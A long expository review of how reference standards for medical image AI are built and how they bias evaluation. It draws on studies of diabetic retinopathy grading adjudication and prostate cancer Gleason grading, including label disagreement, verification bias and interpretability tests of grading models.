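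The grades after discussion differed from the majority vote on 113 photographs, or 6%. Discussion raised the grade on 97 of these and lowered it on 16. Of the 210 photographs graded referable after discussion, 185 were also referable by majority vote, giving the vote a sensitivity of 88.1%. The majority grade was healthy for 22 of the other 25. The vote did worst on mild disease, where the majority grade was healthy for 58 of 125 photographs. Individually, the specialists identified between 74% and 82% of referable disease and rarely graded a non-referable photograph as referable.

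The grades probably went up because the signs are small. If one specialist notices a microaneurysm and the other two don't, a vote discards the observation, but in a discussion the specialist can show it to the others.

Three general ophthalmologists also graded the photographs, and their majority grade differed from the specialists' consensus on 193 of them. A retina specialist then reviewed those 193 and gave a likely reason for each difference.

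| Likely reason | Photographs | Consensus higher | Consensus lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm | 69 | 63 | 6 |
| Artefact or real lesion | 39 | 6 | 33 |
| Microaneurysm or haemorrhage | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| Extent of the lesions | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Haemorrhage or no haemorrhage | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| Other | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The first two rows look like ordinary mistakes. The ophthalmologists overlooked microaneurysms and took dust or marks on the lens for signs of disease. Disagreements over whether a lesion was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage went both ways almost equally often, as we would expect if the two groups drew the line in slightly different places or if the photographs were ambiguous.

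The specialists also refined the rules as they went. The scale is unclear, for example, about whether a photograph with numerous haemorrhages shows moderate or severe disease. The three agreed on definitions that each later described as more precise than those used in everyday practice. They also found that, when grading macular oedema (a swelling at the centre of the retina), some of them had been counting hard exudates within two disc diameters of the centre, rather than the one the protocol specified.

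The consensus therefore corrects some mistakes but also sets a new convention. A doctor who reads the original definitions differently, but reasonably, would score lower against it. The consensus can also be wrong, because the specialists discussed only the photographs on which they had differed. Any sign that all three missed stayed out of the reference standard, so the majority vote's true sensitivity may be lower than 88.1%.

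### The effect on the model's score

Krause and colleagues evaluated three versions of a retinopathy model, from 2016 and 2017, against both the majority vote and the consensus. The table gives each version's area under the curve (AUC) for referable disease, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it.

| Model | AUC against majority vote | AUC against consensus |
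|---|---|---|
| Original model (2016) | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Full new model (2017) | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The new model scores the same against both standards, but it improves on the original by 0.044 against the consensus and by 0.034 against the majority vote. The choice of standard mattered more for detecting any retinopathy, including mild disease. In that task, sharper images raised the AUC by less than 0.01 against the majority vote but by 0.032 against the consensus, from 0.952 to 0.984.

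The size of a microaneurysm helps explain this. In the original model's 299-pixel-wide images, a microaneurysm might fill one pixel or less. At 779 pixels wide, it fills about seven. But if the reference standard has missed many microaneurysms, a model's measured accuracy will improve little when it becomes able to detect them. A team relying on the majority vote might have concluded that sharper images were hardly worth the trouble.

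Krause and colleagues argue that even a small number of adjudicated grades can improve a model. They trained their model on ordinary grades for more than 1.6 million images and used adjudicated grades for only 3,737 images to choose settings such as the resolution. However, the model also had more training data and a different architecture than the earlier model, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the adjudicated grades contributed.

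The new model performed about as well as individual doctors. Its kappa with the consensus was 0.84, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 for the ophthalmologists and 0.80 to 0.91 for the specialists, who had helped set the standard. These kappas are quadratic-weighted, meaning a two-grade difference counts four times as much as a one-grade difference, so they can't be compared directly with the Polish figures.

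### Disagreements that discussion does not settle

Discussion can introduce new errors. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, studied how experts discuss their disagreements about sleep recordings. Experts assign each short segment of a recording to one of five sleep stages, and two experts working independently agree on about 83% of segments.

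The team first recorded three sleep technologists discussing their disagreements in person. They mostly discussed the classification guidelines, but the group sometimes favoured the most dominant members or those who seemed most expert. In other cases, adjusting the display, for instance by rescaling a signal, led to agreement without further argument. They may have disagreed in those cases only because they had been viewing the same data differently.

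Schaekermann and colleagues then built an online procedure that hid the experts' identities and asked them to tie their reasons to specific rules in the guidelines. The main study covered 36 experts and 4,543 adjudicated cases. Some disagreements persisted. Whether the experts could resolve a case depended on their backgrounds, the quality and presentation of the data, and the clarity of the guidelines. The same factors contributed to the initial disagreements, though in different ways. Adjudication also led to significant changes in measurements doctors use to decide on treatment.

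Retina specialists can also confer online. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, compared meetings in person with two remote procedures, in one of which graders assessed individual features as well as overall severity. The grades from all four remote panels agreed closely with those from the in-person procedure, with kappas between 0.92 and 0.96. The panels that assessed features reached agreement in fewer rounds, perhaps because the graders could see where they differed.

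A record of the discussion is also useful because it includes the reasons for a diagnosis, which a final grade leaves out. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*, a 2020 study of ten non-specialist eye-care professionals, those who read the experts' discussions understood these reasons better than those who learned only which of their answers were wrong.

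Conferring to reach a single grade also hides any disagreement that remains. In a study of Thailand's national screening programme, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) had pairs of retina specialists take turns revising their grades. If the two still disagreed after each had graded an image three times, a senior specialist decided. The reference standard then contained one grade for that image, as it did for images on which both had agreed from the start.

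### Reviewing only the disagreements

The Thai study compared Krause and colleagues' model with the 13 people who graded photographs for the country's health regions. On 25,326 images, the model detected 96.8% of referable disease, compared with 73.4% for the regional graders. The graders were slightly better at identifying images without referable disease, with a specificity of 98.0% compared with the model's 95.6%.

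Reviewing every image would have taken specialists too long, so they reviewed those on which the model and the regional grader disagreed and at least one of the two had called the disease referable. When the two agreed, their answer usually became the reference standard, so a case they both missed was counted as correct for both.

Suppose 100 images in a collection show referable disease. The model catches 90 and the human grader 75. Specialists review every disagreement and always get it right, but nobody reviews the images on which the model and grader agree. If both miss five of the diseased images, the reference standard contains only 95 diseased images. The model's measured sensitivity is then 90/95, or 94.7%, although its true sensitivity is 90%.

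| Diseased images that both miss | Diseased images in the standard | Model's measured sensitivity | Grader's measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 95 | 94.7% | 78.9% |
| 10 | 90 | 100.0% | 83.3% |

In general, if *s* is the true sensitivity and *m* is the share of diseased images that both miss, the measured sensitivity is

*s*′ = *s* / (1 − *m*)

The model and the grader are equally good in every row, but the more their mistakes overlap, the better they both appear. If the grader also misses every case the model misses, the model gets a perfect score.

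To estimate the size of the problem, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues had the specialists review a random 5% of the images on which model and grader agreed (1,250 images). The specialists confirmed the shared answer 96.2% of the time. Extrapolating from this sample to all the agreed images reduced the model's sensitivity from 96.8% to 86.2% and the graders' from 73.4% to 61.1%. The model was still more sensitive than the graders, but the share of referable disease it missed rose from about 3% to 14%. Specificity fell by about two points for both, which implies that the specialists also rejected some referrals on which model and grader had agreed.

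The correction is uncertain because it depends on only about 48 overturned answers. Even so, checking a random sample of agreed cases takes little work, can reveal shared errors, and would improve any study of this kind. *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, an English study, also sent disagreements between graders and software to arbitration.

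The Thai analysis also excluded any image that either the model or the regional grader rated ungradable, which removed 4,595 of 29,943 images. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the model look better. Because trained readers differ so much over which images are gradable, the result can also depend on who excludes them.

### Which signs the models used

A model can give the right grade for the wrong reasons, so researchers have also compared the signs it uses with those on the scale. In the TCAV experiment described earlier, Kim and colleagues found that the network's grade 4 depended much more on signs that doctors associate with that grade than on a sign with no diagnostic value. For grade 1, the network used microaneurysms, as the scale requires, but also the aneurysms that the doctor wanted it to weigh less. Kim and colleagues suggested that experts could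 use such findings to understand and fix a model's errors.

The adjudication study gives some reason for caution about the doctor's remedy. The 2017 model of Krause and colleagues, like the network that Kim and colleagues examined, tended to call mild disease moderate, and did so on 74 of the 125 mild photographs. Krause and colleagues attribute their model's over-grading to setting its thresholds for very high sensitivity. If the other network had similar settings, changing the weight of one sign might not address the cause. Specialists also find the boundary between mild and moderate disease difficult to judge.

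*Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (Storås and Sundgaard, 2024) repeated the test with a newer network and six signs. Microaneurysms ranked highest for grade 1 and new vessels for grade 4, which matches the grading scale. For grade 3, every sign except new vessels had high importance. But for grade 2, the highest-ranked sign was IRMA, which doctors mainly associate with grade 3.

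Storås and Sundgaard found in the data that several images labelled grade 2 contained IRMA. The network had also put several grade 3 images in grade 2. The network's use of IRMA departed from the written criteria but was consistent with the labels people had supplied. We can't tell from the TCAV score whether those labels were mistakes or reflected a different threshold for severe disease.

The TCAV score itself may also be misleading. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that a positive score can result from entanglement, where the direction for one concept also carries information about another. Microaneurysms and haemorrhages often occur together, so a network might appear to use one when it is responding to the other. Storås and Sundgaard reduced this risk by balancing the other signs between their example images and their comparison images. *Explaining Explainability* also recommends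 testing several layers of a network, but Storås and Sundgaard tested one.

They also built a concept bottleneck model based on the six signs. When they corrected its mistakes about the signs on all the test images, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each grade) rose only from 56% to 59%. It rose to 69% when they limited the corrections to images the model had graded wrongly, but in practice nobody would know in advance which images those were. Agreement on which signs are present is therefore not enough to determine the grade, probably because severity also depends on how many lesions there are and how far they extend.

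### Predicting which images will divide graders

If graders can't confer about every image, a model might help to choose the ones that need a second opinion. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, trained models to do this on a large collection of retinal photographs. More than 20% of the images had grades on both sides of the referral threshold. One of their measures of disagreement is the probability that two grades drawn at random from those given to an image will differ. If *p*ₖ is the share of doctors who chose grade *k*, this is

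*U* = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ²

An image that every doctor puts in the same grade has a *U* of 0, and an even split between two grades gives 0.5.

Raghu and colleagues show that calculating *U* from the output of a model trained to predict the spread of grades goes wrong when doctors have information that the model lacks, such as the patient's history. Suppose two patients have identical photographs, but their histories make it clear to every doctor that one is grade 1 and the other grade 3. The doctors agree on both patients, so *U* is 0 for each. Without the histories, the model predicts an even split between the two grades for both patients, which gives a *U* of 0.5 that reflects the missing information rather than disagreement among doctors.

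Raghu and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict disagreement directly. Its AUC for identifying images with high disagreement was 0.78, compared with 0.73 for the ordinary approach and 0.77 for an improved version of it. The advantage over the improved version was small, but direct prediction also did better in every comparison on a separate set of images, where the task was to predict when doctors' individual grades would differ from the consensus that three doctors reached by discussion. The best direct model ranked these images about as well as grades from five doctors would.

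These results are from 2018, and an AUC of 0.78 leaves many disputed images ranked below undisputed ones. A more basic limitation is that the model learns from disagreement, so if doctors consistently make the same mistake on a type of image, it will learn to treat those images as easy. Using it to decide which cases get a second opinion would leave those errors uncorrected.

### Reference standards in 2025 and 2026

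Yan and colleagues reviewed 41 studies of models that grade retinopathy, published up to October 2025, 37 of which used public image collections. They judged eight studies to be at high risk of bias because of the reference standard. Some of the eight did not explain how the graders worked or whether they had seen the model's results, and some used a public collection's labels without checking them. The other 33 reported that experienced ophthalmologists graded without seeing the model's results, which protects against one source of bias but does not mean that the graders discussed their disagreements.

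In the studies that used all five grades, the models' average sensitivity was lowest for mild disease, at 72%, compared with 95% for healthy eyes. Some of the shortfall may come from the labels, since mild disease was also the grade that a majority vote of specialists missed most in 2017.

Products already on the market have similar gaps in their evidence. In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025) identified 36 approved products for analysing eye images and 131 studies of them. In 29 of the studies, researchers compared the AI with people but had no separate reference standard, so they could not tell which was right when the two differed. Seven products had no published evidence of their performance, and fewer than two in five studies were independent of the manufacturer.

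Two studies from autumn 2026 show how much the standard can still depend on a few people. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (Sam, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) tested a portable system in Liberia. Two optometrists graded the images, and a retina specialist reviewed only the cases on which they disagreed or in which they had identified retinopathy. The AI detected 10 of the 11 people with referable disease. But if both optometrists had missed a case, the specialist would never have seen it, and the AI would have been marked right for missing it too or wrong for catching it. The AI raised only four false alarms, so the specialist could have checked those images quickly.

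In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues (2026) relied on a single ophthalmologist in Italy, who had more than fifteen years of experience and did not see the AI's results. They note that using one grader is routine at their hospital and that earlier studies had done the same. Among 1,051 patients, the software flagged all 25 with moderate disease but missed 75 of the 160 with mild disease. It also flagged 161 patients whom the ophthalmologist considered free of retinopathy.

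Some of those 161 may have had mild disease. In the study by Krause and colleagues, even a majority vote of three retina specialists missed 24% of the photographs that the consensus counted as showing any retinopathy. If the Italian ophthalmologist missed the same share, about 58 patients had retinopathy in addition to the 185 who were diagnosed. Each of them that the software flagged would count as a false alarm.

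## Prostate cancer grading: agreement on the grade, disagreement on the features

In diabetic retinopathy, agreement on which signs are present was not enough to determine the grade. In prostate cancer, two pathologists can also agree on the grade while seeing different gland shapes, because several shapes lead to the same grade. Researchers have measured agreement on both the grade and the shapes, and one team has tested whether a model's grades depend on the shapes that pathologists name.

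### From gland shapes to a grade

The prostate contains small glands, each a ring of cells around an open space. Cancer distorts them, and cancers with more distorted glands tend to be more dangerous. Donald Gleason built a grading system on this observation more than fifty years ago. It originally had five patterns, but pathologists no longer report patterns 1 and 2 in biopsies. The table lists the shapes they associate with patterns 3, 4 and 5.

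| Pattern | General appearance | Named shapes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | separate glands | well-formed individual glands; compressed or angular glands |
| 4 | glands that merge or fail to form properly | cribriform glands (sheets of cells with several holes, like a sieve); glomeruloid glands (a tuft of cells inside a gland); poorly formed and fused glands |
| 5 | almost no glands | cords of cells; solid groups; single cells; comedonecrosis (dead cells in the middle of a tumour mass) |

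*Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists* (Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues, 2020) describes how these patterns become a grade. The score for a biopsy is the sum of the two most common patterns, except that a higher third pattern replaces the second. A cancer that is mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4 scores 3 + 4 = 7. The score determines which of five grade groups the cancer belongs to. A score of 3 + 3 belongs to group 1, 3 + 4 to group 2, and 4 + 3 to group 3. Scores of 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 belong to group 4, and anything higher belongs to group 5. Doctors use the group to help decide between monitoring a cancer and treating it.

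The grade doesn't record which gland shapes the pathologist saw, though the shape can matter to the patient. Glomeruloid and cribriform glands both count as pattern 4, but *Three-dimensional analysis reveals two major architectural subgroups of prostate cancer growth patterns* cites earlier work in which cancers with glomeruloid glands came back significantly less often after treatment than cancers with cribriform glands.

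### Where specialists disagree

Egevad, Swanberg and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of areas of grading difficulties in prostate cancer*, collected grades from 23 leading specialists for 87 biopsies, chosen to include difficult cases. At least two-thirds of the specialists agreed on the grade for 51 of the biopsies, which left 36 without a consensus.

In 13 of those 36, the specialists disagreed about whether some misshapen glands were pattern 4 or ordinary pattern 3 glands cut at an angle. A flat slice of tissue may not contain enough information to decide. In seven cases they disagreed about whether pattern 3 or pattern 4 covered more of the cancer. In eight, they disagreed about whether to count a little pattern 3 in a cancer that was mostly pattern 4, which is partly a matter of convention. In the other six, they disagreed about a small area of possible pattern 5.

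Egevad and colleagues also ran an AI system on the biopsies. On the 36 disputed cases, its average weighted kappa with the specialists was 0.53, slightly higher than the 0.50 they averaged with one another. On the consensus cases it was 0.66, below the specialists' own averages of 0.68 to 0.84. The chest X-ray models described earlier showed the same pattern. In this study, though, some of the difference may come from the material, because the AI processed whole scanned biopsies and the specialists graded photographs of selected areas.

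Pathologists' assessments can all be informative even when they often disagree. In *Inter-observer variability of cribriform architecture and percent Gleason pattern 4* (van der Slot, Hollemans and colleagues, 2020), six pathologists assessed tissue from 80 men who had had their prostates removed. The cancer later recurred in 20 of the men. All six pathologists chose the same grade group for only eight men, even with groups 4 and 5 merged. They all agreed for 40 men on whether the tissue contained cribriform or intraductal growth (cancer spreading inside existing ducts). Yet for every pathologist, recurrence was most common in the highest grade groups, and more common among men for whom that pathologist had reported cribriform or intraductal growth. The recurrence rates with and without that growth were 52% and 15% for one pathologist, but only 31% and 22% for another.

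Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa, was 0.63 for the grade and 0.51 for cribriform or intraductal growth, and van der Slot and colleagues conclude that pathologists agree less on the feature than on the grade. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the calculation for the grade gives partial credit for near misses, which aren't possible with a yes-or-no feature.

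### Agreement falls as the features get finer

The most detailed data on the shapes come from Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025), in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*. Their project, GleasonXAI, involved 54 pathologists from ten countries, with a median of 15 years' experience, and produced labels for 1,015 tissue cores, which are small discs of tissue mounted together on a slide. Three pathologists outlined areas in each core and chose a description for each area from a fixed list.

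The team organised the descriptions into three levels. Annotators chose from the most detailed level, the sub-explanations. The team grouped these into nine explanations, which are the gland shapes in the table above, and grouped the explanations into the three Gleason patterns. One set of annotations is therefore enough to measure agreement at each level.

| Level | Fleiss's kappa, lowest to highest | Tissue with a clear majority label | Tissue on which all three agreed |
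|---|---|---|---|
| Gleason patterns | 0.23 to 1.00 | 97.5% | 61.3% |
| Explanations | −0.05 to 0.86 | 86.4% | 45.4% |
| Sub-explanations | −0.22 to 0.85 | 67.8% | 30.0% |

The kappas measure agreement on whether a feature appears anywhere in a core. Each range covers different features and groups of three annotators. A value below zero means a group agreed less than chance would predict. The percentages are stricter because they compare the labels pixel by pixel.

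Some of the fall in the percentages comes from having more labels to choose from. There are four possible labels at the level of patterns, counting benign tissue, and ten at the level of explanations. If three people labelled pixels at random, with every label equally likely, at least two of them would match on 62.5% of pixels with four labels but on only 28% with ten. Kappa allows for chance agreement and still tends to fall as the descriptions get finer, so the number of labels can't be the whole explanation.

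Agreement also varied widely between shapes. Kappa averaged 0.61 for individual glands and 0.50 for poorly formed glands, but only about 0.15 for single cells and 0.18 for compressed glands. For comedonecrosis, it ranged from −0.05 in one group of annotators to 0.85 in another. Each group labelled only about 70 cores, and comedonecrosis was rare, so disagreement on one or two cores could change a group's kappa considerably.

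Many of the disagreements over pixels are about where a feature ends. In about 65% of the spots where all three annotators gave different labels at the level of explanations, one had chosen benign, and the other two had usually chosen different shapes from the same Gleason pattern.

Mittmann and colleagues gave the annotators outlines of areas that earlier graders had assigned to a pattern, and asked which shapes explained it. Annotators who disagreed with the pattern could choose shapes from another one, but all three had received the same suggestion. This probably raised their agreement on patterns more than their agreement on shapes, since nobody had suggested the shapes. If so, the real drop in agreement from patterns to shapes is smaller than the table shows.

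Bulten and colleagues measured how much a suggestion of this kind can change grading. Fourteen pathologists and trainees graded biopsies alone and then, at least three months later, with an AI system's grade and coloured outlines in view. On the 100 biopsies they graded both times, their median kappa with an expert consensus rose from 0.80 to 0.87. The AI may have helped them notice cancer they had missed, or they may have deferred to it. Either way, people who have seen the same suggestion no longer give independent opinions.

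### Training on the disagreement

Mittmann and colleagues then trained a model to outline the shapes, using soft labels. If two annotators call a spot a solid group and the third calls it comedonecrosis, the soft label is two-thirds solid group and one-third comedonecrosis. All three annotators differed on 13.6% of the tissue. Those spots have no majority label, so training on majority votes has to leave them out.

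The model works much like a concept bottleneck. It gives each spot a probability for every shape, and the probability of a Gleason pattern is the sum for the shapes that belong to it:

P(pattern 4) = P(cribriform) + P(glomeruloid) + P(poorly formed or fused)

The team scored the results with the Dice coefficient, which measures how far two outlined areas overlap:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (area 1 + area 2)

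On Gleason patterns, the model trained on shapes scored 0.713, and an equivalent model trained directly on patterns scored 0.691. Training on shapes therefore did not reduce accuracy.

Soft labels made the biggest difference for models trained on the shapes and then scored on the patterns. The largest gap in the study came with one common training method, where the average Dice across classes was 0.625 with soft labels and 0.168 with majority votes. The gap was much smaller when the team scored the models on the shapes themselves. It largely disappeared for models trained on the patterns, where the annotators mostly agreed and a majority vote loses little information.

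The simulations by Richie and colleagues contradict the claim by Mittmann and colleagues that agreement among the annotators is an upper limit on the model's performance. But disagreement did limit what the model displayed. Its map shows the most likely shape at each spot, which was never comedonecrosis, glomeruloid glands or single cells. A majority of annotators had seldom agreed on these shapes either. On 55% of the pixels that someone had marked as comedonecrosis, at least one annotator had marked a solid group.

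The model still gave these shapes some probability, which preserves the minority opinion, but a pathologist looking at the map would not see that opinion. This matters because comedonecrosis is a sign of a worse outlook. Soft labels also give a lone annotator a weight of one-third whether that person noticed dead cells the others missed or saw dead cells that weren't there.

### Naming a model's features from pathologists' votes

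The GleasonXAI model can grade only from the named shapes. Most grading models have no such restriction, and their output alone doesn't show whether they use the shapes. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) built a system that let them test whether a model does, described in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*.

The team used UNI2-h, a general-purpose model of tissue images, to turn each small square of tissue into 1,536 numbers. A sparse autoencoder then converted those numbers into 2,048 features, of which about 48 were active at a time. The team first trained the autoencoder on 4,048 prostate biopsies without using any names for the features.

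The features' names came from Mittmann and colleagues' annotations. For each of the nine shapes, the system was trained to predict what share of the three pathologists had marked that shape at a given spot. Every feature had an adjustable gate for every shape, and the training penalised open gates, so the prediction for each shape used only a few features. A feature was named after a shape if its gate for that shape was still open after training.

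This gave names to 69 of the 2,048 features: 24 for cribriform glands, 17 for poorly formed and fused glands, 16 for well-formed glands, 15 for cords, 12 for solid groups and 5 for comedonecrosis. Some features belonged to more than one set. Compressed glands, glomeruloid glands and single cells had no usable set because at least two pathologists had agreed on them in too few places.

In the chest X-ray study, Bouzid and colleagues tried to describe features that training had already fixed, whereas Zafeiriou and colleagues let training adjust the features to fit the votes. The names of the features in the second study therefore partly reflect what the team built into the system, and they can't show that a model would develop a feature for cribriform glands without help.

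The names fit some shapes much better than others. Zafeiriou and colleagues tested them on cores marked by groups of three pathologists whose votes were not used in training, and counted a shape as present where at least two of the three had marked it. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.95 for cords, solid groups, well-formed glands and cribriform glands. It was 0.76 for poorly formed and fused glands and 0.72 for comedonecrosis. Only one of the five comedonecrosis features responded more strongly to comedonecrosis than to any other shape. The cribriform features also worked on biopsies from a Spanish collection, with an AUC of 0.85.

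### Removing the named features

A separate network uses all 2,048 features to assign Gleason patterns, so it could do this without relying on the 69 named ones. To test this, Zafeiriou and colleagues set the named features for a pattern to zero and counted how many spots the network still assigned to that pattern. For comparison, they did the same with 20 random sets of unnamed features. Each set had as many features as the named set, and its features were active about as often.

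| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in the network's calls | Change after random removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −98% | −10% to +11% |
| 4 | 34 | −49% | −8% to +12% |
| 5 | 20 | −90% | −15% to +31% |

The named removals cover 506 slides, and the random ones cover a subset of 100. The named removals had similar effects on that subset (−98%, −54% and −88%). Removing the features for well-formed glands also raised the number of pattern 4 calls by 52%. The network seems to treat a lack of evidence for well-formed glands as a sign of a higher pattern, much as Gleason's system does.

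When the team removed the features, most of the model's calls for two patterns disappeared. This is better evidence than a TCAV score, which shows how a model's output would respond to a small change along a concept's direction.

The random sets are a weaker control than they look, though, because they match the named sets in how often their features are active but not in how strongly. The named features make up 3.4% of all the features but account for about 42% of the total activity in tumour tissue, so removing a named set probably removes much more information than removing a random set of the same size. A fairer control would use features that respond to tumour and match the named ones in strength. For patterns 3 and 5, the gap is wide enough that it would probably remain under that control.

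About half of the pattern 4 calls remained after the features were removed. Removing the cribriform features alone eliminated 32% of the calls, and removing those for poorly formed and fused glands eliminated 33%. Zafeiriou and colleagues point out that pattern 4 is the broadest of the three patterns, and *Automated detection of cribriform growth patterns in prostate histology images* lists five kinds of growth within it. Zafeiriou and colleagues also note that glomeruloid glands have no features of their own, but these glands were among the rarest shapes in the annotated cores, so they are unlikely to explain the half that remained.

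Poorly formed and fused glands are a better candidate, because the features named after them detect them only moderately well. Much of the evidence for this shape may therefore lie in unnamed features. This shape also accounts for the largest group of disputed cases in Egevad and colleagues' study. If the pathologists' votes were inconsistent, they were a poor guide to which features to name during training.

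Other unnamed features may duplicate the cribriform ones, in which case the network can still recognise cribriform glands after the removal. Or the network may rely on something that pathologists have no name for, which could be a real property of the cancer or a shortcut such as the way one hospital stains its slides. The naming procedure can't distinguish these possibilities, because it only covered shapes on the pathologists' list. Pathologists could examine the areas where the network still makes the same call after the removal. If they found mostly cribriform glands there, duplication would be the most likely explanation.

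Even removing the features completely would only show that the network uses them. It could not reveal a mistake that all three annotators had made about a shape.

### One model, three pathologists and three scanners

Zafeiriou and colleagues also compared the system's grades with those of three pathologists on slides it had not been trained on. *The PAR dataset* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection of 339 biopsy slides from Erbil, Iraq. The pathologists graded without seeing one another's grades or any from an AI. The first two are general pathologists in Iraq. The third, a specialist in Norway, graded only 59 slides. The team scanned each slide on three machines. The table gives quadratic-weighted kappas.

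| | Pathologist 1 | Pathologist 2 | Pathologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist 1 | – | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Pathologist 2 | 0.81 | – | 0.75 |
| Model, Leica scans | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Model, Grundium scans | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Model, Hamamatsu scans | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

On the Leica scans, the model agrees with the pathologists about as well as they agree with one another. The only detectable difference is that the model agrees with pathologist 2 less than pathologist 1 does.

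The pathologists' agreement with each other is a less demanding standard than a kappa of 0.81 suggests. Muhammad Ali and colleagues report that pathologist 1 put 41 slides in grade group 5, while pathologist 2 put 86 there. Pathologist 1 put 97 slides in groups 2 and 3 combined, and pathologist 2 put 15 there. Given these totals, the two can have chosen the same group for at most 83 of the 128 slides that pathologist 2 considered cancerous. Kappa is still high because quadratic weighting penalises small differences in grade lightly, and the two mostly agreed on which slides were benign and which were severe. The difference in their totals suggests that they apply different standards, so a model that agrees fairly well with both may be applying a third standard.

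The drop on the Hamamatsu scans is a clearer failure, and it can be detected without a pathologist's opinion. The model's grades from the Hamamatsu and Leica scans agree with a kappa of only 0.74, compared with 0.87 between Grundium and Leica. The scans show the same tissue, so when two of the model's grades differ, at least one must be wrong. A comparison network that used UNI2-h's output directly, without the sparse features, also did worse on the Hamamatsu scans. Zafeiriou and colleagues conclude that the problem probably arises before the sparse autoencoder.

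### Models trained on what happened to patients

Gleason grades are supposed to predict how a cancer will behave, so researchers can check them against patients' later health. Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues (2021) did this in *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading*, using a model that had learned the Gleason patterns from pathologists. The model measured what percentage of each man's cancer was pattern 3, 4 or 5, and the team used death records to work out how much weight to give each percentage.

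They compared the result with the grades in the original hospital reports using the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher risk score died of the disease sooner. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among 1,517 men, the model scored 0.87 and the reported grades 0.79. The model put 181 of the 436 men in grade groups 3 to 5 into its two lowest risk groups, and none of them died of prostate cancer, though with that many men the true risk could still be as high as about 1.6%.

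Doctors often give further treatment to men with high grades, which might prevent some of the deaths that the grades predict. Wulczyn and colleagues checked the 1,327 men with no known further treatment, and the model's advantage was the same size. However, the team had fitted the model's weights to deaths at the same hospital, which helped the model in the comparison. The grades also came from routine reports, and specialists' grades might have predicted deaths better.

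This model still relied on Gleason's patterns. Eminaga, Saad and colleagues instead trained a model to predict biochemical recurrence, a rise after surgery in the blood level of PSA, a protein made by the prostate (*Artificial intelligence unravels interpretable malignancy grades of prostate cancer on histology images*, 2024). They divided the model's scores into four risk groups, which only partly match the Gleason grades. For example, between 27% and 31% of the cancers with pattern 5 fell into the second-lowest risk group.

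In two Canadian cohorts, the new groups predicted deaths from prostate cancer better than the Gleason grade groups did. In an American cohort, the Gleason score fitted the data on deaths somewhat better, but the difference could have been due to chance. No man in the lowest-risk group died of prostate cancer in any of the three cohorts.

Eminaga and colleagues asked five pathologists to sort sets of images from the four groups by how malignant they looked, without telling them about the model's grouping. Four put the sets in the same order as the model, and the fifth partly agreed. The pathologists described the low-risk images as mostly pattern 3 and the high-risk ones as mostly patterns 4 and 5.

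Eminaga and colleagues used Gleason patterns to choose their training images, although they present their system as independent of human readers. They left out pattern 5 and took pattern 3 images only from men whose cancer had not returned. A model trained on those images would learn to associate pattern 3 with low risk, so it isn't surprising that pathologists recognised pattern 3 in its lowest-risk group.

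Models can also end up close to Gleason's system without this kind of selection. Raju (2026, *GD-MIL*) argues that much of what image models learn about recurrence is a stand-in for the grade. Across 487 patients, the best model that used only images had a C-index of 0.64, compared with 0.69 for a simple calculation from grade, stage and age. Raju then trained a model while discouraging it from encoding the grade, and combining its score with the same clinical information gave a C-index of 0.70. The gain is small and comes from a single collection, and Raju did not check how much information about the grade remained in the model.

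*Deep learning from routine histology improves risk stratification for biochemical recurrence* (Grisi, Faryna and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence that slides contain useful information beyond the grade. Combining its best model with CAPRA-S, a standard risk score that includes the Gleason score, improved predictions in all four test groups. On its own, the model did worse than CAPRA-S in three of the four.

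Grisi and colleagues tested what a version of the model had learned by removing small squares of tissue one at a time and measuring how the predicted risk changed. A pathologist then looked at the squares with the largest effects. Many of the squares that raised the risk contained large cribriform glands, fused glands or single cancer cells, as expected from Gleason's system. But some forms of pattern 4 lowered the risk, and one cluster of squares that raised it contained little or no cancer and consisted mostly of the muscle and connective tissue around the glands.

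When a grade and an outcome-trained model conflict, patient outcomes are the better basis for deciding between them, because the grade is meant to predict outcomes. But this requires data from many patients. If a man with a 20% risk of recurrence has one, that doesn't show that anyone misread his slide. The result also depends on how researchers define recurrence. For three of Grisi and colleagues' test groups, it was defined as two PSA readings of at least 0.2 ng/mL, and for the fourth as a single reading of at least 0.1 ng/mL. Many men with a recurrence by either definition will not die of prostate cancer.

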